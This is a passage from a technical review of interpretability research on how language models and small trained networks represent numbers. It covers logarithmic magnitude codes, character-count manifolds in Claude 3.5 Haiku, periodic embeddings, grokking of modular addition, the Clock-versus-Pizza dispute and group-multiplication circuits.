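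They then compared the steps between the average positions of successive groups. The growth factor, β, is the length of each step relative to the one before. It would be 10 if position were proportional to the number and 1 if the scale were logarithmic. A β below 1 means even stronger compression. The values ranged from 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 for Llama-3.2-1B. In five of the six models, the numbers were in nearly perfect order along the line. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose rank correlation was 0.41, so its β of 1.14 means little.

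Larger numbers also have more digits, and the number of digits grows roughly with the logarithm of the number. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of matching length. The best line captured 31 to 60% of the variation for numbers and only 16 to 24% for letters. But Pythia also put the letter strings in order, with a β of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers, so some of the apparent compression may come from length.

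*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) separated the two better. The study put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in neutral sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and gave them to versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. Cacioli measured the distance between the model's activity for every pair of numbers and tested whether the difference between the numbers or between their logarithms predicted it better. In Llama's best layers, differences between logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, and plain differences explained 14 to 32%. Logarithms also predicted distance better in all of the upper 16 layers of both models, for numbers, for durations from a second to a year, and for lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Qwen-2.5-7B, tested on numbers, gave the same result. Digit count had a separate effect but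 accounted for only 8 to 15% of the variation, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm.

Cacioli suspects that the cause is how often each number appears in text. In 500,000 web documents, small numbers were far more common than large ones, and a code that is more precise for more common numbers would be roughly logarithmic. This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not retrain a model on different data. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-2-small, the years of the twentieth century seem to lie on a logarithmic scale with wider gaps between recent years, which are the larger numbers. This hints that frequency matters, because the spacing is hard to explain by size but makes sense if texts mention recent years more often.

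These results are compatible with the helix. A projection onto one line cannot show a circle, and apart from 15, all of Cacioli's numbers from 10 upwards end in 0, so they have the same phase in the cycles of 2, 5 and 10. Cacioli planned to look for leftover periodicity only if the logarithmic model fitted badly, and it did not. The two kinds of code can also coexist. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that the direction separating odd from even digits in Qwen2.5-Math is at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, so a model can change a representation along one direction with almost no effect along the other.

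### How the probe can decide the answer

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) conflicts less with these findings than its title suggests. Zhu, Dai and Sui trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B to predict the logarithms of numbers with 2 to 10 digits, not the numbers themselves. The predictions followed the true values closely, but fewer than half were within 1% of the actual number. A probe with an extra layer did no better. AlQuabeh and colleagues take the imprecision as a sign of compression. Cacioli also regards the two sets of results as compatible, because a linear probe can recover values from a smoothly compressed scale.

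AlQuabeh and colleagues got conflicting results when they repeated their analysis with partial least squares (PLS). PLS finds the direction most closely related to the numbers themselves, while PCA ignores the numbers and finds the directions with the most variation. The table gives β for each method, where 1 is logarithmic and 10 is linear.

| Model | PCA | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
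| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral's number line is logarithmic by one method but more stretched than a linear scale by PLS, although the PLS figure is very uncertain (±8.28). If the numbers lie along a curve in a space with thousands of dimensions, they may be bunched up when projected onto one direction and spread out when projected onto another. PLS favours directions that push the largest numbers far apart, because the largest numbers dominate any relationship with the raw values.

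AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because it doesn't use the target values. But Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that PCA optimises one statistical property of the data, which may not lead to the most natural explanation. Cacioli's distances are better evidence for compression because they don't require choosing a direction, but they can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten out.

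A probe's accuracy also depends on the text in which the numbers appear. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, also trained probes to predict logarithms. For Mistral-7B, the typical error was 2.3% when every number appeared in the same question template, but 19% for numbers in scientific papers. Even within the template, a probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56, compared with over 0.99 for a probe trained on both). Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% figure to overfitting to the template. They suggest that the model may represent numbers with different roles in a paper in different parts of its activity, so that a single probe cannot decode them all.

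### Whether models use their sense of size

Weber's law, familiar from experiments on people and animals, holds that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size, called the Weber fraction. A logarithmic code with constant noise predicts this because it places 10 and 12 as far apart as 100 and 120, which makes the two pairs equally hard to tell apart.

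Cacioli tested the prediction with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's Weber fraction was 0.18, with a wider margin. Mistral has the same logarithmic geometry, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. It also scored only 50% on plain pairs such as 47 and 83, because it chose by position.

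Llama and Mistral both did no better than chance on durations and lengths. The questions mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting units, such as minutes to hours, rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli planned a single-unit follow-up for this case but did not run it.

Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50 to 70% correctly, while a linear probe on their activity picked the larger number 94 to 99% of the time. After training on such questions, the models averaged 92%. GPT-4.1 scored 94% without this training, so the weakness may mostly affect small models.

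Results from interventions are mixed. Cacioli pushed Llama's activity along the direction for size while the model compared two numbers. In layer 5, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times the effect of a random push. In layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, the effect was barely larger than that of a random push. The direction came from a probe fitted to 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well, and the weak effect in layer 23 could be due to using the wrong one.

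Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activity in layers 14 to 19 towards larger values as it answered addition problems, and the answer went up in up to 73% of cases. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but the test counted any larger number as a success. Another of their experiments suggests that exact addition relies on the individual digits. While the model worked out 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activity at the digit 7 with activity from the same position in 9999. A probe can read the value of all the digits so far from the activity at such a token, but the model answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, as if only the 7 had become a 9. This fits Levy and Geva's finding of a separate circle for each digit.

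### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the line breaks, a model has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word, although tokens don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly. In their main example, the line has used 42 of its 50 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

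Gurnee and colleagues used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to find ten features whose activity depended on the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. They compare the features to place cells because each covers one stretch of the line. The stretches get longer at higher counts, so the features represent larger counts less precisely, as on a logarithmic scale.

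Together, the features trace a twisting curve formed by the average activity for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which by itself would have suggested a straight line. The researchers started with such probes and report that they made little progress until they learned from the features what to look for.

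To test the curve, they replaced the part of the activity that represented 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing these dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

A second curve, stored at the line-break tokens, represents the width of the line. An attention head multiplies a transformed version of the current token's activity with a transformed version of an earlier token's, and the resulting score determines how much the head draws on the earlier token. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the transformation rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score is then highest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

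This would not work if both quantities were positions on a straight line, because the head would multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would score 2,100 with 8 characters left, while a count of 70 and a width of 150 would score 10,500 with 80 left. A straight line would also need either tiny gaps between neighbouring counts or very large values at the far end.

A single boundary head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. In later layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A classifier built from this geometry scored 0.91 on real line breaks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

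Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the prediction of a line break in the aluminum example by inserting the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Some of the counting heads attend to this string, so inserting it diverted their attention. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports curves similar to Claude's in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of line breaks, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted only 20%, a difference T-Tech attributes mainly to the training data. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so it is unknown whether they also use boundary heads.

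### Why ripples are not a period

The counting curve has ripples. The code for a given count is similar to the codes for nearby counts, dissimilar to those further away, and slightly similar again to those further still. Gurnee and colleagues show that this apparent repetition results from packing many values into few dimensions.

Their simplest model is a ring of points, each similar only to its neighbours. With 150 points, an exact representation takes 150 dimensions. The best version in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves that go round the ring once and twice. If all five have equal weight, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

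s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity between two points on the ring is 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 72, −0.25 at 108 and 0.2 at 180. It rises again on the far side of the ring, but only to 0.2, so points on this rippled curve remain easy to tell apart. On the period-10 circle for numbers, by contrast, 37 and 47 have a similarity of exactly 1, because a periodic code discards the difference between values one period apart.

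The wavelengths also have a different origin. The period of 10 stays the same whether a list of numbers ends at 100 or at 1,000. In T-Tech's experiment, the lines were 150 characters long and the main turn of the curve had a fitted period of about 155 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the curve went round roughly once without repeating. T-Tech used only one line length. Testing longer lines would show whether the period grows with the range, as this explanation predicts.

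Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a related result for simple word embeddings. If how often two years appear together in text depends only on the time between them, then under some further assumptions the coordinate along each main direction of the embeddings is a sine or cosine wave in time. The long waves set the overall shape of the curve formed by the years' embeddings, and the short ones add ripples. These waves appear even though history does not repeat, and a linear probe can still recover the year from the embeddings.

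A wave in one coordinate is therefore weak evidence of a periodic code. A better test is whether values a full period apart have the same activity in the part of the code under study. By that test, the helix's period-100 circle is closer to a magnitude code when the numbers run only from 0 to 99.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and number size

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activity for each value of a quantity and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variation between the averages. The last column gives the range of the best probe scores across the three models.

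| Quantity | Values | Directions needed | Probe on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Code indentation | 0–5 | up to 3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | up to 4 | 75–82% correct |
| Number size (power of ten) | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Table columns are the clearest success, and Gurnee and colleagues found rippled curves for both rows and columns in Claude. Bassi and Tomar also count bracket depth as a success, but the evidence is weak. Their probe was at least 99% correct on its training data, so it was mostly overfitting. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were also nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 was clearly different. A single direction can therefore capture most of the variation by separating text inside brackets from text outside them, without encoding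 depth.

The pattern was most clearly absent for number size. The averages formed no ordered path, and the features for particular sizes responded erratically. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads strongly rearranged the codes for indentation but kept them in order, much as the boundary heads do with character counts. Heads that rearranged the codes for number size almost as strongly did not keep them in order.

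Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values. The probes then did far worse than after swaps of random directions, even for number size, so the information is concentrated in those directions. Bassi and Tomar did not check whether the swaps changed the models' output.

They propose that clean curves appear when a model can tell the value from the token itself, and break down when it has to gather information from elsewhere. The character count is a strong counterexample because it depends on every token since the last line break. Bracket depth also fits poorly, as an opening bracket looks the same at any depth.

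The type of text may explain more of the failure. Bassi and Tomar took their numbers from web pages, where a number may be a date, a price or part of an address, while Cacioli put every number into the same few neutral sentences. Yuchi and colleagues' probe also lost much of its accuracy when it was applied to scientific papers instead of a template. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that isolated digits do form an ordered line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, as do months and adjectives of size. Each of the three has its own set of directions in the model's activity, so a probe that finds one order would not find the others.

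## Training experiments that show when periodic number codes appear

The pretrained models in the last two sections differ in training text, tokenizer, design and size, so comparing them cannot show which of these produces a periodic code. That requires training networks while changing one factor at a time, as Fu and colleagues did with language models. Several other groups have trained much smaller networks only on clock-face arithmetic.

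### Spikes without readable residues

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All the models used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a single token for each number up to 999. They included a transformer and two recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, that keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a 1997 design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory.

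The number embeddings of every network had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the linear probes gave very different results. The table shows how well a probe could read the last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, procedures for adjusting the weights during training.

| Network | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
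| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet probes could not read any residue from its embeddings. It was also the smallest network, with 101 million parameters outside the embeddings compared with the transformer's 189 million, but size is probably not the reason, because probes also failed on LSTMs with 4 and 12 layers. Adding residual connections, which give the network a running total like a transformer's residual stream, did help, raising the probe score to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. These connections may help because they let corrections from the output reach the embeddings more directly during training, but the experiment doesn't test this.

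Probes also failed on the raw counts of each number in the training text. These counts have the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The LSTM's spectrum looks much like that of the counts, so its number embeddings may hold little more than how common each number is. Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that build embeddings from which words occur near each other, scored in between, at 29.3 and 27.1 for the last digit.

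### How a large spike can leave residues unreadable

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's failure with a theorem. Sort the N embeddings into T classes by their residue, where T divides N. The matrix S_B describes how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and S_W describes how far the members of each class scatter around their own average. Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Then

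trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N,

where the trace adds up the spread over all directions. The spikes therefore measure how far apart the class averages are, and nothing about the scatter within each class.

If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, so no linear probe can classify every number correctly. A model with fully readable residues must therefore have power at that period. According to the theorem, a zero Φ_T also means that no linear probe can do better than guessing, but this is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

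The theorem also states that Φ_T can be as large as one likes while every linear probe stays as close to guessing as one likes. The proof uses embeddings that are single numbers:

e(n) = A·r + B·m,

where r is the residue n mod T and m is the number of complete cycles below n. For T = 10, the number 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. The constant A sets the distance between neighbouring residues, and B sets how far a number moves with each further cycle. One of the paper's illustrations uses A = 5 and two values of B:

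| Number | Position with B = 0.03 | Position with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
| 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

With B = 0.03, all the numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly. With B = 31, the numbers with any given last digit are spread over the whole line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each. Every long stretch contains the ten digits in nearly equal numbers, so the probe is right about a tenth of the time, and at best 10.9% of the time for 1,000 numbers.

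The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases. The average of m is 49.5 for every last digit, so changing B shifts all ten class averages equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

However, power at a period does not always produce a visible peak. With B = 50, the position of each number is exactly 5n, an ordinary number line. This version has as much power at period 10 as the other two, but so much at neighbouring frequencies that no peak stands out. The example with B = 31 does keep a visible peak, as the LSTM does.

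The trained models' embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, so scatter within classes makes last digits harder to tell apart only if it lies in the same directions as the differences between the class averages, as it did in the LSTM. The LSTM's within-class variance was 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest, and even its best direction for telling last digits apart worked about a hundred times less well than the transformer's. Residual connections reduced the variance ratio to 1,048.

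### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer and changed the data. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from another document. A sentence about 12 eggs and 250 grams of flour might become one about 3 eggs and 911 grams. In another version, they redrew every number at random, keeping only how common each one was. They also limited how many tokens or numbers the model could use at once.

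| Change | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers at once | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens at once | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers at once | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens at once | 51.7 |
| 4 tokens at once | 47.4 |
| 1 number at a time | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | near 0 |

The spikes were nearly identical in all these models, so the frequency of each number is enough to produce them, but it is not enough to make the residues readable. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 shows that the model learns much of its information about last digits from the words around a number. Some information also comes from the order of the numbers, since the swapped numbers kept that order and gave better results than random ones. No single source accounts for the whole score, and a model trained without two numbers ever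 appearing together reached 45.0, about half of the original.

The unchanged transformer scored 96.1 for residues modulo 2, 63.5 modulo 5 and 34.9 modulo 4. Residues modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, although probes can read some of them in larger pretrained models. Residues modulo 5 are harder to read than the last digit, even though the last digit determines them, probably because numbers with the same residue, such as 2 and 7, are at opposite points on a period-10 circle. A linear probe can't group such numbers together unless the embeddings also contain a separate cycle of 5.

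Power and probe scores both rose smoothly during training. Fu and colleagues then trained two of the models on sums of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers, and the original model learned faster than the one that had seen random numbers. Readable residues may have helped, but the original model had also learned all the other connections between numbers and text, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

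### Learning from sums alone

A model can also learn the code without ordinary text, and then the tokenizer matters most. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on only addition problems. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. They ran each task with both optimizers and two seeds, which determine the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

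All the models trained on longer numbers had sharp spikes and almost perfectly readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues also trained a probe to map each embedding to a point on a circle. The probe classified the last digit correctly in 84% of held-out cases for a model trained on the longer numbers, but only 11% for one trained on the shorter numbers.

They say this happens because longer sums force the model to do arithmetic on a cycle. The tokenizer splits 4,567 + 8,765 into (4, 567) + (8, 765), and the answer is (13, 332). To get the final token, the model has to add 567 and 765 and drop the thousand from 1,332, which is addition modulo 1,000. These models use the same embeddings to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the need to do modular addition also shapes the embeddings.

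When every sum is below 1,000, the same examples are correct for addition modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or on an ordinary number line, so training doesn't favour any particular period. With Muon, the models had spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run learned to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. Probes stayed near chance throughout. The lack of a favoured period probably also explains why the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights on short sums had no spikes.

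Another test changed only the tokenizer for a model adding 6-digit numbers. The model had the usual periodic code when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, and had neither spikes nor readable residues when most numbers were single tokens. This is good evidence that the tokenizer matters, but the single-token version also has up to a million number tokens, so the model sees each one far less often.

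The argument from wrapping round is incomplete, because it explains why a cycle is useful but not why the cycles have periods of 2, 5 and 10. A circle that goes round 7 or 389 times between 0 and 1,000 would also close up correctly. To find out where the periods come from, Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in other bases and trained models on 6-digit addition in each:

| Base | Factors without a common divisor | Readable residues |
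|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none | none |

The periods in these models therefore come from how the numbers are written. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between bases to the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

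Three bases are limited evidence for such a general explanation. If the explanation is right, base 12 (3 × 4) should give readable residues and base 9 should not. The base-16 model also had spikes, but at arbitrary frequencies, and it may have a periodic code that these probes cannot detect. Small networks that add modulo a prime number use such a code, even though a prime cannot be split into smaller factors.

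### A small network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made modular addition a standard test case with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. The network soon got all the training problems right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly began solving nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

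The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113, so going from 0 to 113 takes k turns around the circle. Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each of the 113 numbers has its own point on every circle. The circles do not sort numbers into residue classes, because their periods are not whole numbers (113/14 is about 8.07).

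The network combines the angles of a and b with the trigonometric formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five frequencies. The correct answer gets the highest possible value, 1, from every circle. One circle would not be enough, because an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 from the circle with frequency 14. The circle with frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 does well on both of these, with 0.994 and 0.961, but gets −0.56 from the circle with frequency 52.

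Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by removing parts of the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they also showed that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes and built the circles between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed what the network had memorised.

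### What changes from one training run to the next

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. All five networks added on circles, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies in use |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five runs. Some variation is expected because 113 is prime. Multiplying all the numbers by the same factor modulo 113 keeps every correct sum correct but turns a circle with one frequency into a circle with another, so the task does not favor any frequency. In decimal text, however, a period of 10 is different from a period of 9 or 11, which is why different language models can learn the same periods when these networks do not.

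*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the choice of frequency as a lottery. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies that compete during training, and which one wins depends on how strong each was at the start and how well its phases were aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why waves appear at all, and traces them to statistics of the training examples.

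The number of frequencies is more predictable than their identity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that a network with m randomly chosen frequencies gives the right answer a clear lead with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus and a clear lead means more than a share δ of the highest possible score. For n = 113, a lead of one tenth and a probability of one half, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus of one million, twelve are enough. The formula gives a sufficient number, but trained networks follow the same pattern, and the count of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

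This holds only for networks that learn their embeddings or have more than one hidden layer. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs uses every available frequency, about n/2 of them, and the researchers do not know why. They also trained networks modulo 66, a composite number, and found that these tended to use frequencies that sort the numbers into exact residue classes. The same tendency could explain why the language models trained on sums settled on 2, 5 and 10.

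It is less clear how often networks use circles. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) calls sparse Fourier codes "a universal property" of networks that have grokked modular addition, but it examined only two multilayer perceptrons and one transformer, with one seed each. *The Clock and the Pizza* found circular embeddings in only 34.31% of its one-layer transformers that solved every held-out problem. With two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

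Their strict criterion required the four main directions of the embeddings to be almost pure waves. Many of the networks also had unusual widths or weakened attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* examined neurons instead of embeddings and found that a single wave fits the vast majority of those in the first layer. Some of the networks without circular embeddings may therefore still compute with waves.

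### The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza

Even networks with circular embeddings may differ in what they do next. *The Clock and the Pizza* argues that Nanda and colleagues' network uses the Clock, which adds the two angles, and that closely related networks use the Pizza, which works from the midpoint of the two points. Each procedure predicts a different score for the answer c. With w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, the scores for one circle are

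Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre, the factor is zero, and every answer gets the same score. For 3 and 5, the factor is 0.87. If a network uses the Pizza, its confidence should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

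The researchers compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed at a constant value. The constant-attention network's scores for correct answers depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and three circles, which have different blind spots, gave 91.4%. The standard transformer's scores depended much less on the difference, and it reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

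Networks trained with different mixes of constant and learned attention showed a fairly sharp boundary between the Clock and the Pizza. More learned attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to cross the boundary. A plausible reason is that attention multiplies its inputs, and only the Clock requires this multiplication.

In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double that angle. Earlier work had not explained how it does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the doubling had been confirmed only by checking the output for every possible input. It interprets the step as numerical integration, in which many neurons each contribute one sample and adding the samples approximates the area under a curve.

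In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two kinds of network differ. They trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and compared four designs. Two were transformers, one with learned attention and one with constant attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings of the two numbers, and the other placed them side by side.

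They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape of each group's input across all pairs of numbers. In both kinds of transformer and in the network that adds the embeddings, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. The Pizza should produce a disc because midpoints fall inside the circle, while a Clock should produce only the circle's edge. They found the disc even in a trained network that the earlier researchers had published as an example of the Clock.

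The network that keeps the two embeddings side by side had a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which records the two angles separately. Adding the two points on their circles projects the torus onto the flat disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all four designs use the same family of shapes, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

Their mathematical argument assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b. This assumption excludes a Clock, whose first-layer neurons have waves in a + b. The evidence for the assumption is good but indirect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* replaced the neurons of many trained networks with fitted waves of this kind and found no loss of accuracy. However, in transformers with more than one layer, it also found waves in a + b after the first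 layer.

Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads in their network multiply waves of the two numbers, which is what a Clock should do. The recent results make it likely that the first-layer neurons of both kinds of transformer receive nearly the same input. These results do not explain why the standard transformer's confidence in its final scores depended much less on the distance between the two numbers than the other transformer's did.

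### From addition to other operations

Researchers can also miss a periodic code if they list the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this ordering makes a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 seem to use all frequencies at once. Some researchers had seen the same pattern in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime and concluded that multiplication needs a less interpretable method than addition.

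Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Multiplying these numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, so their product is the sixth power, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the network's embeddings have only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by adding angles on circles. A flat spectrum with the numbers in their usual order is therefore weak evidence that a network has no periodic code.

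In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question to groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. Addition modulo 113 is one example, since each number corresponds to a rotation. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the network has to predict the result of one rearrangement followed by another. The order of the rearrangements matters, so no set of circles can represent this task.

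They propose that networks represent the two operations being combined as matrices, multiply them, and compare the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in a plane, and the procedure is the same as the Clock. A group has a limited list of basic matrix representations, and these take the place of frequencies. For the rearrangements of five objects, the simplest useful representation only records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Other representations use matrices with four to six rows.

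Transformers and multilayer perceptrons trained on seven groups, with four seeds each, all showed evidence of the procedure. But 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects varied in which representations they learned. Most learned two, typically the even-or-odd one and one with four rows, while some learned more. None learned the one with six rows. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than multilayer perceptrons.

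Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network. Some representations were much more common than others, so chance alone does not explain which ones the networks learned. Simplicity does not fully explain it either, because the networks clearly preferred one of two representations with four rows that are about equally complex.

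This work found that, in the neurons that matter most, the component that represents the combined operation accounted for only 11% of the variation, compared with 77% for the two separate inputs. When the researchers removed that component, the network did worse than guessing. A component that explains little of the variation can still produce the answer. In the dispute over the Clock, this means that the disc that captures 99% of the variation may not be the whole mechanism.

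Researchers disagree about whether networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and found a different procedure. The 120 rearrangements of five objects can be sorted into five cosets by where they move the fifth object, just as numbers can be sorted into residue classes by their last digit. Stander and colleagues found that the networks identify the answer by combining information about several such groupings, much as residues modulo 3, 4 and 5 together identify a number below 60.

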